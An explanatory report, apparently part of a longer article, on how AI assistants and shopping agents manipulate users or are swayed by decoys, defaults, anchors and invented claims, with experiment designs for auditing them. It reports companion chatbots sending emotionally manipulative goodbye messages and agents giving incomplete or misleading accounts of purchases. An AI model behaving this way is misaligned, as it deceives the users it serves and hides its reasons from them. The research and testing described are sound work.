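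Behaviour that suits a company does not prove that rewards produced it. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, interviewed Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, whose team studied five popular companion apps. The chatbots answered nearly 40% of goodbyes with an emotionally manipulative message. People then stayed longer, most of all when the message hinted that they were about to miss something. A reward for long conversations could have caused this, but so could an instruction from the company or the many stories in the training data in which a lover begs someone to stay.

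### Telling accident from design

Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly choosing which option the system is rewarded for selling. If a company always wants to sell Fast, and Fast also suits most customers, an assistant that recommends Fast may be serving either the company or the customers. The test needs one version of the assistant that is rewarded when customers buy Fast and another that is rewarded when they buy Basic. A third version gets the same training, but its reward is unrelated to the plan. Some customers see a plain list with no assistant.

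Suppose the results are as follows.

| What customers used | Chose Fast |
|---|---|
| Assistant rewarded for selling Fast | 58% |
| Assistant rewarded for selling Basic | 46% |
| Assistant with no reward for either plan | 52% |
| Plain list | 45% |

The 12-point gap between the first two rows follows the reward, so the reward caused it. The 7-point gap between the last two rows cannot come from a sales goal. The assistant may have learned to praise faster plans, or it may have explained something useful about speed. To find out which, researchers could give another group a balanced set of facts and see which plan they choose. If all three assistants had sold Fast to 58% of customers, the reward would have made no difference, and something else would have caused the lean towards Fast.

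Researchers can easily leave out an assistant with no goal, but they need one for comparison. In the experiment with sponsored books, the neutral chat served as that comparison.

About 270 customers per group would usually be enough to detect a gap of 12 points. But adding customers can't make up for testing only one assistant of each kind, because two training runs with the same reward can, by chance, produce assistants that behave differently. The company would have to train several assistants of each kind and check that the gap appears across them.

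A gap that follows the reward shows the company the reward's effect, though it still doesn't prove that anyone there wanted the assistant to steer people. If the company sees the 12-point gap and keeps the reward, it is knowingly allowing the steering.

Regulators and consumer groups usually can't retrain a company's model, but they can test it for brand bias by swapping labels. The faster of two internet plans, at 300 Mbps, would be labelled as the assistant's own company's in half of the test conversations and as a rival's in the other half. If the assistant praises speed only when its own company sells the faster plan, its advice depends on the brand. This swap wouldn't detect a habit of favouring whichever plan costs more, so the testers would have to vary the prices separately.

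## AI agents that are swayed while choosing for someone

Suppose a user tells an agent to find a good broadband plan and order it. The agent opens a provider's page, which lists Basic, Fast and the decoy Plus, with Fast already ticked. It orders Fast and tells the user they now have 300 Mbps for $50 a month. The message doesn't mention Plus or the ticked box, so the user can't tell whether either one changed the agent's choice. A user who opened the page themselves could at least have noticed that Fast was already ticked.

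The assistants that promoted sponsored books were instructed to do so, but this agent may have no instructions except the user's, and the influence comes from the page. This influence differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands for the agent in a web page. A ticked box is an ordinary feature meant for human customers, so a filter for hostile commands would probably miss it.

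### Decoy candidates for a job

In an early test of decoys, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and a rival had the reverse. The decoy had two years and five, which was less of both than the first candidate but more patient care than the rival.

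Adding the decoy raised the target's chances for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where the effect appeared once the decoy had the same level of degree as the target. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the bias. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit it by submitting a second, weaker CV. Both models are now old, and each candidate was described by little more than two numbers or degrees, a format that also favours decoy effects in people.

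### Defaults and suggestions in a game

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared eight language models with people in a game. Each round offered several baskets of prizes, and some prizes were worth more points than others. Players couldn't see how many of each prize a basket contained, but they could spend 2 points to reveal one of these numbers. In one version, half the rounds began with the offer of a default basket, which players could accept or decline.

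People chose that basket in 51% of rounds without the offer and 88% with it. With the offer, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 99% of the time, and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini almost always did. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it 89–91% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for people, so the paper's title overstates the result for defaults.

Taking the default was also usually sensible, because that basket had the most prizes. Random play earns 150 points and perfect play about 184. GPT-4o Mini earned 143 points without the default offer and 180 with it, while people earned 161 and 175.

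In some rounds, the game suggested a randomly chosen basket before play began and revealed its largest number for free. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, and the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. Without suggestions, people and GPT-4o both earned about 171 points. With early suggestions, people earned 172 and no model earned more than 159. Accepting a suggestion helps if it is a good one, but a provider that preselects Fast may have chosen it for its profit margin.

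### Agents on a shop page

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser, a setting closer to real shopping than a game played through text. They ran 3,600 agents on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent visited a simulated online supermarket and picked one of two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta.

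Some agents saw a neutral page. Others saw a page where one product in each pair was preselected or had a label saying it had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Half the agents used high reasoning, a setting that makes a model work through intermediate steps before it acts, and half had reasoning switched off. The table shows how often agents chose the target product.

| Page | No reasoning | High reasoning |
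|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 50% | about 50% |
| Target preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Target labelled as highest in satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

The agents may have preferred one milk even though they chose the target 50% of the time on the neutral page. Each product was the target for half the agents, so the rate would be 50% even if every agent preferred the same milk. If they all did, a rate of 92% would mean that agents kept the default 84% of the time when it was the milk they would otherwise have rejected.

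Reasoning weakened the default's effect mainly in the larger models. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share keeping the default fell from 84% to 48%, so the default no longer had a clear effect. Halimeh and colleagues also report that reasoning made agents about 70% more susceptible to the satisfaction label, but this is a change in odds, and the share rose by only 2 percentage points.

The label gives the agent information about quality, so following it may be good judgment. The preselection gives little information unless the shop picks its defaults to suit customers. However, the agents were only asked to select their preferred products, with no budget or instructions about brands, so they had little reason to reject anything. A user who asks for a plan under $35 gives the agent a reason to untick Fast, but the experiment does not show how often an agent would untick it.

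### Anchoring between AI negotiators

An agent may also have to bargain with a seller's agent. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated negotiations over 161 items from online classified ads, running two negotiations per item in each of three conditions. In the first, the seller had no special instructions. In the second, the seller was told to open above its target price, and in the third, the buyer also knew about this tactic.

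A buyer scores 1 if it pays its target price and 0 if it pays the highest price the researchers counted as acceptable. The score can fall below 0. The table shows how much of that score each buyer lost when the seller opened with a high price. The two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, faced the same sellers as the ordinary models listed above them.

| Buyer | Score with no tactic | Loss from high opening | Loss when warned |
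|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. Their results for QwQ, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5, support this with or without a warning, but their results for o1 support it only with a warning. Without one, o1 lost slightly more to anchoring than GPT-4o did. It still got better prices because it bargained harder from the start, which is a different skill from resisting an anchor.

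In one negotiation over an apartment, where the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530, a loss of 0.38 is about $270. In 32 of 50 cases that the researchers read closely, GPT-4o, as the buyer, reported more satisfaction after the seller's high opening, perhaps because the seller then appeared to make a larger concession. A user who asks such an agent whether the deal went well may get a misleading answer.

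The higher opening price may not be the only cause of the higher final price. In the apartment example, the opening price rose by $200, from $2,550 to $2,750, but the final price rose by $300, from $2,150 to $2,450. Dividing the second increase by the first gives an anchoring index of 1.5, although even a buyer who simply repeated the anchor would score only 1. Chance could explain this result in a single pair of negotiations, but a seller instructed to use a tactic may also concede less later. To isolate the anchor's effect, researchers would have to change the opening price and keep the seller's later behaviour the same.

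### Why some sales language fails

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) seems to show that agents resist most of these effects. The researchers asked three models to choose between a well-known skincare product and one from an invented brand. Both had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. With neutral descriptions, the models chose the invented brand about 4% of the time. The table shows how often they chose it after the researchers added persuasive text to its description.

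| Model | Clinical trial and dermatologists | Popularity and user results | "Anchoring" | Scarcity | "Loss aversion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 69% | 34% | 32% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 81% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Average | 73.3% | 50.7% | 12.9% | 11.6% | 9.6% |

These results conflict less with the other experiments than they appear to. The anchoring text claimed that such a formula typically costs two to three times as much, a vague comparison with other prices that is closer to a reference point than to an anchor. The text on loss warned of skin damage but did not describe the same outcome both as a gain and as a loss. Chu and Hou did not test defaults or decoys, so their low figures are not evidence that agents resist them.

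How large an effect looks also depends on the starting rate. A rise from 4% to 12.9% multiplies the odds by about 3.6. The same change in odds would raise a 50% rate to 78%, which would look like strong influence in the supermarket experiment. This conversion is rough because it uses an average across three models that predicts none of them well. Nearly all of the anchoring effect comes from GPT-4o-mini, and Claude never switched.

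The most successful text cited a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants, which Chu and Hou had invented. A real trial would be a good reason to prefer the product. An agent that believes the citation is therefore using relevant evidence without checking its source, which is a different failure from letting an irrelevant number or a ticked box determine its choice.

### What a seller's sentence is worth

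When agents choose a product almost every time, the percentage no longer shows how strong the influence was. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure it in money instead. They give a model two products that match on price, rating and specifications, and add a sentence to one of them. They then raise that product's price in steps until the model chooses it only half the time. If S(g) is its share of choices when it costs a proportion g more than the other product, then

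price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2

The audit ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines. Six of the conditions won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On the $50 Fast plan, that range is an extra 80 cents to $10.70.

The audit also tests framing more cleanly than Chu and Hou did. One product was described as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers, and the other as returned by 1 out of 10. The facts are the same, but the positive version had one of the largest price-equivalents. At equal prices it won less often than a scarcity claim, so the usual measure, wins at equal prices, would have put the two in the wrong order for a seller who wants to charge more.

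Buecheler and colleagues do not treat every price-equivalent as a mistake. A sentence about 10,000 customers may carry information about quality, whereas the two versions of the return rate differ only in form. The team also had to balance the order of the products, because models favour the first one. In a balanced test, a model that always picks the first product will choose each product half the time, so it will look indifferent between them. Researchers could measure the effect of a default in the same way, by raising the price of the preselected product until the agent deselects it.

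### Vertical tacit collusion

A shopping platform ranks the products, and sellers write the descriptions. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, argues that both can learn to exploit an AI agent's biases without any agreement between them. In ordinary tacit collusion, rival firms keep prices high by watching and responding to one another. Here the platform notices only that some rankings earn more, and sellers notice that some descriptions sell more. The collusion is "vertical" because the platform and sellers work at different levels of the market and do not compete with each other.

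The evidence is a simulation with one platform and six sellers, who learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. It contains no language model. A formula plays the agent and gives each product a score:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

The chance of choosing a product rises exponentially with its score. Being among the top three adds 0.90 to the score, and being first adds another 0.40. A badge adds 1.20, each level of manipulative description adds up to 0.50, and a decoy adds 0.40.

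The agent's choices depend largely on these numbers. The best seller offers a quality of 0.90 at a price of 0.49, and the worst offers 0.20 at 0.32. Without any bias, their scores differ by only 0.054, so the agent is about 6% more likely to choose the best than the worst. Moving a product from the middle of the list to first place adds 1.30 to its score, which makes the agent about 3.7 times as likely to choose it as an equal product that stays in the middle.

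Affonso defines consumer surplus as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. He measures harm as the fall in that surplus compared with a market where the platform ranks by quality and sellers describe products honestly.

| Who learns to exploit the agent | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Adding the two separate effects would give a fall in surplus of only 17.4%. Sellers alone help consumers because better sellers earn more per sale and can spend more on promotion, while the platform still ranks by quality. Once sellers can buy a high position, the worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%. Position bias causes most of the loss, since surplus falls by 29.4% with only that bias switched on and hardly changes with only the decoy bias.

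The simulation shows that harm follows from these assumptions, not that it occurs in any market. Some of the assumptions rest on measurements, such as tests Affonso cites in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of a product list 77% of the time. But the value for badges comes from research on platform endorsements and consumer choice, and the value for decoys draws partly on classic research with people. The weight on quality is a choice, and other evidence conflicts with it. In one of Chu and Hou's experiments, ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in models' rankings and position only 6.5%, though the quality differences were large.

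The extra harm from joint learning falls from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points when Affonso triples the weight on quality and makes the biases equal. It nearly disappears when the agent is unbiased.

Competition between sellers may also limit the harm. In Chu and Hou's tests with ten brands, the known brand's share fell from 100% to 19.8% when one invented brand cited a clinical trial, but recovered to 93.8% when all nine invented brands did. To test Affonso's argument, researchers could let a platform and several sellers adjust real pages for real models, then measure what users end up buying.

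### The same choice from a different cause

There is no reason to assume that a model keeps the preselected milk because of effort, implied advice or a sense of loss, which may keep people with a default. The model's training text may link preselection with recommendation, or the model may keep the default because that finishes the task in fewer steps. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that learned shortcuts and training to please users could both contribute, but their experiment can't separate these causes. They compare reasoning settings with fast and slow thinking in people, but do not claim that models have either.

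AI models can end up with the default about as often as people do but behave very differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in the basket game. Without examples of human play, it always declined the default when the game offered it, but often picked the same basket later. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose without revealing any numbers, while GPT-4o Mini often paid to reveal them in multiples of five, as if working through whole rows or columns.

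Remedies may therefore not carry over from people to models, or from one model to another. Warning people about anchors made no difference in the 2022 replications, but warning o1 halved its loss in the price negotiations. Decoys still swayed GPT-4 after it was warned about them.

Models are also easier to study than people. A seller can start a fresh session with the same model thousands of times and keep whichever version of the broadband page sells the most Fast plans. It is hard to measure how susceptible one person is to anchoring, but that gives little protection to someone who delegates the choice to a widely used model. The agent's developer can run the same tests before release, using pages where the default or the decoy steers the agent towards a plan that the user's instructions rule out.
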